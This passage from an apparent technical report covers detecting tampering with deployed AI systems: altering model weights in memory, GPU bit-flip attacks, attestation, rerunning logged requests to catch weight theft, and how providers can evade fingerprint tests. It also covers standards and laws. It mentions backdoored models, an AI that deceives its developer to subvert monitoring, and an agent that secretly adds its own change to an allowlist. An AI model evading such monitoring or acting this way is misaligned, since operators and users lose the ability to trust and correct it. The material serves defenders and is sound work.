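If an attacker controls the publisher's releases, the publisher list can't raise an alarm, while the neglected strict list still has a 20% chance of catching the change. The broad publisher list is better only against tampering that it doesn't permit, and the LiteLLM cases show that malicious releases from trusted publishers do occur.

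The argument also assumes that a strict list must produce more alerts than people can read. Grouping identical changes leaves the example operator with few enough alerts to investigate properly, without allowing any additional changes. How quickly people stop paying attention is also uncertain, since extra false alarms did not make volunteers in the login experiment miss significantly more real ones. A strict list does cost more to maintain, but Sedgewick and colleagues observe that it may still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents incidents that would be expensive to repair.

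An operator who still gets too many alerts can widen the allowlist, starting with parts of the system where even the worst permitted change would be harmless, such as logs and documentation. The operator should keep checking weights, serving code, system prompts and safety filters against exact hashes.

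## What can change while the stored files still match, and what would show it?

Even a list of exact hashes covers only the files on disk, while a running model uses a copy of its weights in memory. The server makes this copy when it starts, loading the weights into the memory of its accelerators (the graphics chips and similar processors that do the model's arithmetic), where they can stay for weeks. If somebody alters the copy, the nightly check still reads the unchanged files on disk, so every hash matches.

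### The gap between checking and using

Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose a server finishes checking its files at 9:07 on Monday, copies the weights into accelerator memory at 9:08 and runs until the next release on Thursday. If someone alters the weights file between the check and the copy, the server loads the altered weights. A change made on Tuesday to the copy in memory would leave the files as they were, so further disk checks would not detect it.

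Spoczynski and Melara trace the problem to the main processor computing the hashes while the accelerators use the weights. The weights therefore have to move between them after the check. Tinfoil checks each block as the server reads it from disk. This removes the risk that a file changes between the check and the read, but the weights could still change after they are read.

The code in a server's memory can also differ from the file it came from. Restarting the server replaces altered memory with a clean copy from the disk. This also destroys the evidence, so an operator who suspects tampering should save the contents of memory first.

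### Altered weights in a running system

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this kind of tampering on an NVIDIA computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. After the researchers altered the weights, one model assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The change took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

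To carry out the demonstrated attack, an attacker generally needs network access to one of two auxiliary computers in a data-centre server: a data processing unit, which helps to run the data centre, or a baseboard management controller, through which staff manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off.

An attacker could plausibly get into a management controller. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller software used in data centres and developed nine working exploits.

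NVIDIA told CNN that nothing in the scenarios was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access, which lets devices read and write a server's memory without involving the main processor.

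Despite their disagreement, NVIDIA and Eclypsium both say that protections exist and that their effect depends on how operators configure them. Nobody has published how many data centres leave them off.

The memory protections are settings, so an operator can include them in the baseline. It should record the state of each one, along with the software version of every management controller and data processing unit. An alarm triggered when someone turns a protection off will show that the weights can now be altered, though not whether they have been.

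### Flipped bits and error-correcting memory

Memory can also change without anyone writing to it. Rowhammer is a physical weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of some cells disturbs their neighbours and flips stored bits. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show it on an NVIDIA graphics card. They caused up to eight bit flips, and a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

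That bit was in the exponent of a weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The exponent sets a number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. A weight 65,536 times too large can swamp all the others in a calculation.

Damage on that scale is easy to notice because almost any test request would fail. Flipping a few bits can wreck a model, but it is probably a poor way to make the model output a particular false claim about Taiwan.

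NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits beside the data. These cards seem to have one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The card can then correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two, but it may miss three. GPUHammer caused so few flips that correcting single ones was enough.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off and caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. They found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did.

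With error correction on, one card had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. The researchers also showed that an ordinary program could gain full control of the machine despite the error correction. They did not report altering a model's weights that way, but someone with full control of a machine can alter them without flipping bits.

The attacker has to run a program on the same card, so an operator who never shares its serving machines with outsiders is much less exposed than one who rents part of a card. The experiments also covered only GDDR6 memory, while the largest models usually run on data-centre chips that use another type.

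NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a body that shares computing power among researchers, summarised NVIDIA's advice for its members. The company recommends keeping error correction on but not treating it as a complete defence. It also recommends isolating memory from other devices, reviewing who shares each card, and monitoring corrected errors, uncorrected errors and unexpected resets.

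Monitoring a GPU for errors can reveal tampering without a baseline of the weights. The GPUThor tests produced nearly 200 double bit flips, which the card can detect, for each triple flip, which it may miss. A clumsy attacker would therefore crash the card many times before altering anything silently. A sudden rise in errors can also mean that a card is wearing out, so someone has to find the cause.

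### How attestation works

A server could hash the weights in its own memory but, as with reports on its filter settings, an intruder who controls it can send the approved hash. Attestation gives the job of reporting to hardware that the intruder can't easily alter. It typically works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
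2. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The processor keeps these hashes where later software can add to them but not overwrite them.
3. A checking program on another machine sends the server a new random number.
4. The processor signs the random number together with the hashes.
5. The checking program verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with the baseline.
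6. If everything matches, it releases something the server needs, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the server made when it was still clean. The last step ensures that a server that fails the check never gets usable weights.

The hashes describe what the server loaded, so a later change in memory doesn't affect them. Manufacturers therefore combine attestation, which shows that the right software started, with isolation, which is supposed to keep everyone else out afterwards. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), runs software in a protected virtual machine that the rest of the server's software cannot read or change. Isolation doesn't stop an intruder who exploits a bug in the attested software itself, because that software runs inside the virtual machine.

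Isolation has also failed against people with physical access to the server. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that an attack called TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attack required cheap equipment, physical access and control of the operating system. All three companies exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder hasn't tampered with the system, but much weaker evidence that a technician in the building hasn't, and if the operator rents its servers, that technician works for another company.

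### Hashing the weights on the accelerator

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose moving the hash check to where the model runs. Their software copies the weights into accelerator memory, hashes many pieces in parallel, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, and compares the tree's root with the approved one. In principle, the accelerator then uses the same bytes it has just checked.

They say that checking a typical 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, that the time grows in proportion to the model's size, and that adding accelerators shortens it almost proportionally. The claim of seconds is believable given the hardware. They put the connection between main memory and an accelerator at 32 GB per second, so a 140 GB model takes 4.4 seconds to transfer. An ordinary processor needs about seven minutes to hash a model of that size.

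A check that fast could run repeatedly while the model is in service. One of their examples repeats it every 30 seconds. If somebody altered the weights in memory, as Eclypsium did, this check would find the change within about half a minute, whereas a check of the stored files would miss it. Running it would take some accelerator time away from users. The operator would also need a separate baseline for the weights in memory, because serving software often rearranges them during loading.

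The published design still leaves a gap between checking a model and loading it. In the PyTorch example, the program reads the file and hashes it on the accelerator, then reads the file from disk again to load the model. Any change between the two reads goes unnoticed. The method for models too large for an accelerator's memory has a similar flaw, because it discards each piece after checking it and the server has to load the pieces again later. Both problems look fixable, the first by loading the bytes that the program has already checked and the second by spreading the model over several accelerators.

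A bigger limitation is that the most important part depends on new hardware. Spoczynski and Melara list the fast hashing and the PyTorch connection as available now, but hardware attestation of the result and protection of the check from tampering require TDX Connect, an Intel design that extends the protected area from the main processor to the accelerator. Until an operator has TDX Connect, the check is ordinary software that an intruder who controls the server can replace. Even then, the operator has to trust the accelerator and its built-in software.

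### Rerunning a sample of real requests

Another approach is to check the server's answers instead of its memory. A trusted second copy of the model reruns some requests the live system has already handled, and staff investigate if the results differ by too much.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a scheme to detect theft. They were worried about an intruder who controls a server and smuggles the weights out by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. Their scheme has three stages:

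1. The system that receives users' requests logs each request and answer, the versions of the model and code, and the seed, a number that determines the random choices made while writing the answer.
2. An isolated server picks some of these records at random and processes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team reviews large differences.

A thief who hides data in an answer has to replace some of the words that the model would have chosen. Altered weights also make a model choose different words. Comparing the answer with a trusted copy's output cannot distinguish between theft, tampering and a bug, because it measures only whether the trusted copy would have produced the same text. This is useful to an operator looking for unauthorised changes, because the same comparison can detect tampering as well as theft.

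**Allowing for rounding.** Even an unaltered copy of a model doesn't always produce the same text, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. In an AI service, the order can depend on how many other requests the accelerator is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the comparison method, cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to one input in 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most likely next word.

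If the trusted copy wrote its own answer from scratch, one different word would send the rest of the text in a new direction. It therefore reads the live system's answer and works out, at every position, which token (a word or part of a word) it would have chosen next. For each candidate it computes

score = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

where the temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The token with the highest score wins. The measure of disagreement is the winner's score minus the score of the token that the live system actually chose. Here are some invented scores for the next word after "You should go to the":

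| Live system's choice | Trusted copy's score | Gap to the winner | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 8.31 | 0 | Match |
| emergency | 8.29 | 0.02 | Rounding could explain it |
| pharmacy | 3.10 | 5.21 | Suspicious |

To decide how large a difference to accept, the operator first runs the comparison on machines it trusts and records how much their results differ.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens from honest copies matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. When the live copy's weights were compressed to 4 bits, 300 tokens of output were enough to detect the change. With that much output, a random batch from the altered copy looked more suspicious than a random honest batch over 99.9% of the time.

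Mixed hardware makes the comparison less sensitive. When the honest machines used two kinds of NVIDIA chip, their outputs differed more from one another, and a small rise in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, became harder to detect in one of the two models tested. An operator like Anthropic, which runs its models on three families of chips, would do better to set separate limits for each family.

Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-alarm rates for their largest model. The rate is below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, in the abstract but 10<sup>−2</sup> percent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. Their method classifies each token separately, so an operator who rechecked 1,000 answers of 500 tokens a day would get 5,000 false flags at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one. At either rate, staff should look for answers or servers with many flags instead of investigating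 each flagged token.

They also found that about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score, so they added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top few choices before randomness was applied. A token that fails only the first test is "suspicious", and one that fails both is "dangerous". They calculate that under this rule a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text to carry stolen data, so stealing a large model would take over 200 days instead of one.

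Neither paper tested malicious changes to weights. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, a wrong seed, a wrong temperature and simulated bugs, which all affect a large share of answers, whereas a backdoor may affect almost none. The attack in *BadEngram* changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters in one experiment, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). If a tampered model behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger, the comparison will probably detect the tampering only when the sample includes a triggered request.

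Suppose an operator rechecks 1% of requests and someone uses the trigger ten times a day. The chance of rechecking at least one of those requests is 10% after a day, 50% after a week and 95% after a month. If someone uses the trigger only once, the operator has a 99% chance of missing it. The operator also has to score each answer separately, because an average over thousands of answers would hide a single bad one.

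The log should also store what the user sent, and the trusted copy should add the approved system prompt itself. If the log stores the text after the server has added a tampered system prompt, the trusted copy will receive the same prompt and its output will match the live system's. The trusted copy should not share all its code with the live system either. Karvonen and colleagues present a 2025 fault in how Anthropic's system chose the next word as the kind of error their method could catch, but a checking server with the same fault might well have passed the faulty answers.

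Reading a finished answer takes much less computation than writing one, because the accelerator can process all the words at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the difference at three to ten times. Rechecking 1% of requests would therefore add 0.1–0.3% to the computing bill, or two to seven servers for an operator with 2,000. The operator also has to keep users' conversations long enough to recheck them, which may conflict with its privacy rules.

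The scheme assumes that an intruder has not reached the checking server, cannot edit the log and cannot predict which requests the server will pick. Rinberg and colleagues suggest cutting the checking server off from most of the network. This is feasible because the server doesn't have to answer users quickly.

A server can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the right computation, so nobody has to repeat the work or trust a checking server. But these proofs are far too slow for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

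### Test inputs that react to changes

A company that hands its model to a hosting provider may have no access to the servers, logs or random seeds, so it can only send requests and check the answers. These checks are useful even when there is no sabotage. Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi K2 model, compared tool use by providers' copies with tool use by a reference copy, and some providers reached only 61–72% similarity.

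Black-box fingerprints are test inputs chosen to make such checks efficient. Suppose an image classifier is 99% sure that one photo shows a cat, but only 51% sure about another. A small change to the weights probably won't affect the first answer, but it may well change the second from "cat" to "dog". The owner collects or constructs inputs like the second photo, records the original model's answers and later sends the same inputs to the provider. If the answers differ, this suggests that the model has changed.

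A dishonest provider can evade fingerprint checks by keeping a copy of the original model. It uses the original to answer any fingerprint it recognises and gives everyone else the tampered version. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves that the quality that makes fingerprints efficient also helps the provider recognise them.

**The bound.** An input's sensitivity is the probability that its label changes when someone modifies the model, for a specified mix of modifications. Let *a* be the average sensitivity of the fingerprints, *b* that of ordinary inputs, and Δ = *a* − *b* the advantage of using fingerprints. Now let the provider sort incoming requests into fingerprints and ordinary inputs. Its accuracy is the average of two shares, the fingerprints it recognises and the ordinary inputs it correctly leaves alone. Hoque and colleagues showed that

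best achievable accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|) / 2

The reason is simple. The provider can modify a copy of the model itself and treat an input as a fingerprint whenever the modified and original copies disagree about it. This recognises a share *a* of the fingerprints and leaves alone a share 1 − *b* of the ordinary inputs. The average of the two is (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2, which is (1 + Δ) / 2. Guessing would give 50%, so any advantage over ordinary inputs gives the provider an advantage over guessing. (In statistical terms, the total variation distance between the two kinds of input is at least |Δ|.)

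For a fingerprinting method called IBSF, *a* was 45.8% and *b* was 7.1%, so Δ is 0.387 and the provider can be right at least 69.3% of the time.

Real detectors did much better than this minimum. Hoque and colleagues tested five fingerprinting methods on three types of image classifier and three image datasets, with 30 modified models for each of the nine combinations. The modifications included further training, backdoors, flipped bits and compression. The researchers trained detectors to recognise fingerprints from the values inside the model as it processes an input.

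When the provider knew which method the owner used, the detectors recognised 96.1% to 100% of fingerprints and wrongly flagged at most 4.8% of ordinary inputs, on average. The table gives the average number of requests an owner needs to send to see ten changed labels. The figures without filtering follow from the rates at which labels changed.

| Test inputs | Provider doesn't filter | Provider filters out fingerprints |
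|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 20 | At least 450,000 |
| IBSF | 22 | 61,400 |
| PublicCheck | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 48 | 1,651 |
| SSF | 77 | 96,400 |
| Ordinary images | 141 | 143 |

Each of the five methods beats ordinary images when the provider is honest, but when the provider filters queries, ordinary images are more than ten times as efficient as the best of the five methods because they contain nothing for a detector to recognise.

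Keeping the fingerprinting method secret helps somewhat. When detectors were tested on a method they had not been trained on, they still recognised at least 98% of the fingerprints from three of the five methods, but only 54% from PublicCheck and 66% from MiSentry. In the owner's best case, the provider was looking for MiSentry's fingerprints but received PublicCheck's, and the owner needed only 44 requests.

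The bound explains only part of this result. SSF had the smallest sensitivity advantage, 0.059, which guarantees the provider an accuracy of just 52.9%, yet the detectors recognised 99.8% of its fingerprints. They must have been picking up other traces of how SSF constructs its images. Better-disguised fingerprints might therefore be harder to detect, so Hoque and colleagues designed MAZE, a method that keeps its images close to ordinary ones. Detection fell to 60%, but the labels of successfully altered images changed only 7.2% of the time, barely more often than those of ordinary images. MAZE also failed to produce an altered image in 26% of attempts.

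All these tests used image classifiers that return a single label. Hoque and colleagues did not test the fingerprints that researchers have proposed for language models. The bound should still apply if the owner reduces each answer to "changed" or "unchanged". But a long answer contains far more information than a label, so an owner who compares the whole text might need fewer requests.

### Choosing between the checks

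| | Attestation and hashing in memory | Rerunning logged requests | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Any changed bit in the data it measures | Changes that affect sampled answers | Changes that affect the answers to chosen inputs |
| Misses | Changes between measurements, and flaws in the approved model | Behaviour that no sampled request triggers | Whatever a provider hides after recognising the test |
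| Costs | Suitable hardware and some accelerator time | A trusted copy, stored conversations and 0.1–0.3% more computing | Tens to hundreds of requests, if the provider doesn't filter |
| Requires trust in | The chipmaker, and anyone who can open the server | Whoever runs the log and the checking server | The provider not to treat tests differently |

In the case of the altered model that told a user with chest pain to stay at home, hashing the weights in memory would find the alteration at the next pass, whatever anyone had asked, but the new hash would not show its purpose. Rerunning requests would find the alteration only after someone had asked about chest pain and the sample had included that question. Investigators would then have both the harmful answer and evidence of what the approved model would have said. A fingerprint would probably help only if the alteration also affected the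 fingerprint's answer.

A joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, states that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," according to Help Net Security. The same article describes a backdoor that the security company ProjectDiscovery put into a small Qwen model, which made it hand over a project's credentials when it saw a trigger. Any number of tests without the trigger could have missed the problem, but comparing the model's hashes with the original publisher's would have revealed it at once.

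An operator that runs its own servers can start rerunning requests without waiting for new hardware, and should check now that its memory protections are on. Attestation is worth adding where the hardware supports it, especially on rented machines, where the operator can't see who has access to the operating system. A customer with only a provider's public interface can check the least. If the model is open-weight, the customer can ask the provider to turn off random sampling, save some ordinary requests and answers, and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy, as Karvonen and colleagues did with several providers of a Llama model. If the weights are secret, the customer has no trusted copy and can only compare the provider's answers with earlier ones.

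## What do standards and laws require, and what do AI companies say they do?

A customer who can't inspect a provider's servers has to rely on the rules that bind the provider and on what the provider says about itself. The most detailed rules on detecting unauthorised changes come from general computer security. The newer AI laws in California and the European Union protect model weights, but neither specifically requires an operator to compare its deployed system with a baseline.

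### NIST's catalogue of controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures, called controls, for US government systems. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, assigns many of these controls to classes B, C and D, of which D is the strictest. A cloud company that wants federal customers has to meet the controls for its class. The catalogue is voluntary for most other private companies.

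FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* reproduces control SI-7, which requires an organisation to "employ integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" and to act on any it finds. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* contains the matching controls for baselines and approvals. A number in brackets marks an optional addition to a control, though FedRAMP may make the addition compulsory for some classes.

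| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | A current, documented baseline | B, C, D |
| CM-3 | Review, approval and records of changes | C, D |
| CM-3(1) | Software that blocks changes until someone approves them | D |
| CM-5(4) | Two people to authorise a change | None |
| CM-6 | Approved settings, and monitoring of changes to them | B, C, D |
| CM-7(5) | A list of permitted programs, with all others blocked | C, D |
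| SI-6 | Tests that security functions work | C, D |
| SI-7 | Detection of unauthorised changes | C, D |
| SI-7(2) | Automatic notification of a mismatch | D |
| SI-7(5) | An automatic response, such as a shutdown | D |
| SI-7(6) | Cryptographic methods of detecting changes | None |

No class requires cryptographic hashes or approval by two people. The lack of a hash requirement probably matters little, because most integrity tools use hashes anyway. The lack of a two-person requirement is more serious, because a company can meet the standard while letting a single engineer approve a change to a safety filter.

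The catalogue also leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, including which software and information SI-7 applies to. If an operator writes "operating system and installed programs", somebody could raise a safety filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 without causing an SI-7 alert, and the operator would still comply with the control. If the operator instead writes "model weights, container images, assembled prompts, and filter policies and settings in force", the control covers nearly everything that matters. SI-6 has a similar blank, and an operator that lists its safety filter there has to verify that the filter works, for example with test requests.

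A customer therefore learns little from hearing that a provider complies with SI-7. It should ask what the provider wrote in the blanks.

### NIST's unfinished AI overlays

NIST is working on versions of the catalogue for AI, called overlays. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system, adds explanations and can fill in some of the blanks. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the series will address components such as model weights and configuration settings. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

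The most detailed document so far is an outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It proposes including SI-7 and the controls on approving changes, restricting who can make them and managing settings. It also proposes SI-7(5), the automatic response to a mismatch, for systems of moderate importance, although FedRAMP requires it only in its strictest class. An operator with hundreds of false alarms a day could not shut down a server for each one, but SI-7(5) also lets operators choose milder responses.

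The outline covers only predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. Separate volumes on generative AI and on AI developers are to follow. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The January outline was still the newest document on the project's page when NIST last updated the page on 20 October.

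A second NIST project, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers cybersecurity risks from AI more broadly and was a preliminary draft last December. For now, operators have to adapt the general catalogue themselves.

### Advice from governments and RAND

The clearest official advice on this subject is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in April 2024. It recommends continuously scanning AI models and their host computers for tampering, and monitoring each model's architecture and settings for unauthorised changes. It also advises operators to keep code, models, parameters and settings in a version control system that tracks every change, to require two people to control access to the weights, and to prepare to return automatically to the last good version.

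The agencies' guidance covers weights, serving code and settings, and recommends both prevention and detection. It doesn't address safety filters specifically, although an operator could reasonably apply the same advice to them. The agencies wrote it for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, so the leading AI companies are not its main audience. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect operators to adapt it to their own circumstances.

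RAND, a research organisation that cannot enforce its recommendations, gives more specific advice about weights in an appendix to its guide to securing the AI life cycle. The appendix lists 19 controls for model weights at deployment. Two of them are to verify the weights regularly and to use hashes, checksums and digital signatures to do so. The guide's main deployment page includes encryption and access restrictions but omits these two controls and has no other integrity check.

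The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government intends it to form the basis of a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

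The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word could mean weights that the public can't download, which would include those behind most commercial chatbots. It could also mean weights of models that nobody outside the company can use yet, in which case protection would end at launch. The first reading seems better because the law defines a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available. But the law also requires companies to publish each model's "release date", apparently meaning its launch date, which supports the second reading.

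On either reading, the clause leaves out most of a deployed system. The law defines a model weight as a learned number in a frontier model, so the clause doesn't cover prompts, thresholds or serving code. It also doesn't cover the weights of a small classifier that filters a frontier model's answers, because the classifier is not itself a frontier model. Another clause requires companies to describe their measures against catastrophic risks. Those measures may include filters, but the clause doesn't mention protecting the measures from tampering.

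The law also lets the company choose its method. A company could promise nightly hash checks or describe only who has access to the weights. It must keep any promise it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it is doing so. Specific promises are therefore useful to customers but risky for the company, which gives it a reason to write vaguely.

A company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised modification of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater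 catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report an AI agent that secretly added its own change to an allowlist, but would not have to report a human engineer who did the same.

The public won't see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without company names.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement is broad enough to cover changes to serving code and filters, but it may not cover changes made by a company's own staff, since it refers to third parties. The article also calls for measures to detect attacks where appropriate. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data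 and deceptive inputs, but not edits to a running filter.

Article 55 sets separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including a requirement for adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives more detail. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

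The code's security commitment is mainly about theft. It covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and doesn't name unauthorised modification. Signatories must protect the weights until they publish or delete them, so the commitment covers models that people can use but not download, a question that California left open. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model free, but not for tampering, because users of a weaker model can still receive altered answers.

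Several of the measures would still help against tampering. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores the weights, limit which people and programs can access the weights, and review that access at least every six months. They install intrusion-detection software on all networks and devices, and use attested hardware "as appropriate". They can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

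The code defines insider threats to include senior managers and AI models as well as ordinary employees, which matches Banerjee and Aarne's concern about executives and misaligned agents. One of the code's objectives is to reduce the risk of sabotage to the training and use of models. But the only measure it lists for this is checking the training data for tampering, which would not reveal a change to a deployed model.

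The EU's code covers safety filters in more detail than California's law does. The European Commission lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs among its examples of safety measures. Signatories must assess whether their safety measures work as planned and whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt and describes all the safety measures and their limits. A company must repeat the full risk assessment before releasing any deliberate change that seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

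The report must also include a changelog, but this records changes to the report itself, so a company could adjust a filter's threshold fifty times between editions without listing any of the adjustments.

| Document | Force | Weights | Serving code and settings | Safety filters | Detection of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Required for federal cloud suppliers, by class | If the operator lists them | Settings always, code if listed | If the operator lists them | Yes |
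| Joint guidance | Advice | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| RAND's deployment controls | Advice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | Law | "Unreleased" ones | No | Only as a safety measure | Left to the company |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | As part of the system | As part of the system | As part of the system | For attacks, where appropriate |
| EU code | One way to comply with the law | Until published | Partly | Yes, as a safety measure | Of intrusions and disabled safety measures |

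An operator can report a change only if it notices it. Suppose the operator in the earlier example took a week to discover that somebody had raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, and knew of no injuries. In California, it would probably have nothing to report, because the weights had not changed. Under the EU's code, the episode might count as a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the episode seriously undermined the operator's case that the risks were acceptable, the operator would have to update its report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

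### What the companies say

Company statements about change control vary widely in how much evidence they provide, and promises provide the least. xAI's promise to enforce prompt reviews after May 2025 and Anthropic's promise of broader prompt tests in 2026 both address the failures that led to them, but a promise can't show whether the company carried out the measures or whether they worked.

Descriptions of existing practice are more useful, especially when they include awkward details. Google acknowledges the exception for machine-learning code when describing its approval rules, and Meta and OpenAI have published results for their automated reviewers. But all this comes from the companies' own staff, and none of it measures how often a company detects an unauthorised change to its weights or filters.

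Microsoft's joint paper with NVIDIA makes a good argument that operators should use integrity checks, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish which model it is. The paper gives no evidence about what Microsoft does on its own servers.

Outsiders have been able to test one promise, that xAI would publish Grok's prompts. Simon Willison found the published record incomplete, and the Future of Life Institute later found it out of date. Anthropic's published prompts are more current, but readers can compare them only with one another, not with the text on Anthropic's servers.

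These examples are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Google has written at length about code approval because it sells a similar service to cloud customers, and a company with equally strict rules may not have described them. A company that publishes its failures can also look worse than one that does not.

An independent test would be better evidence. An auditor could plant harmless changes in weights, serving code, prompts and filters, then report how many the company found and how quickly. The EU's code calls for regular outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and it doesn't specify a test like this. Companies that have such reviews must send the available reports to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

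### Should companies disclose their changes?

Public disclosure makes it harder for an operator's own staff to hide changes. A user found the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt because the prompt was visible. An internal allowlist would have accepted the edit if a reviewer had approved it. Disclosure can therefore reveal changes that the company approved but its users would object to, which change tracking can't do. Customers could also use disclosures to check whether a drop in quality began on the day of an update.

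The argument for secrecy is strongest for safety filters. Someone who knows a filter's word list can avoid the words on it, and someone with a copy of the classifier can try thousands of versions of a dangerous request in private until one gets through. The operator's test requests have to stay secret too. Even the dates of changes can reveal something, since a hurried update suggests that someone has just found a way past the filter.

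The European and Californian rules both let companies withhold some details from the public. The European Commission asks companies to publish summaries of their reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, leaving out details that would undermine safety or security measures. The AI Office gets the full version, apart from anything that national security law requires a company to remove. California lets companies remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years.

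A company can disclose that a filter has changed without revealing the filter's contents. Anthropic told users the direction and size of the August 2026 change to its biology filter, but didn't give them the classifier. Companies could do the same for every significant update.

For smaller changes, the company could publish a dated hash of each approved version and show the version itself only to an auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the company had not rewritten its records.

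A plain hash would not keep a threshold secret, though. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so an outsider who knew the rest of the settings file could hash every version in an instant and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and giving that number only to the auditor. With a 128-bit number, an outsider would have to try up to 101 × 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, which is not feasible.

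Published hashes prove that a version existed on a certain date, but not that the servers were running it. To check that, the auditor would also need either attestation from the servers or reports of the settings in force, and permission to examine any servers it chooses without warning.

Different parts of the system call for different degrees of openness:

| Information | Public | Auditor or regulator |
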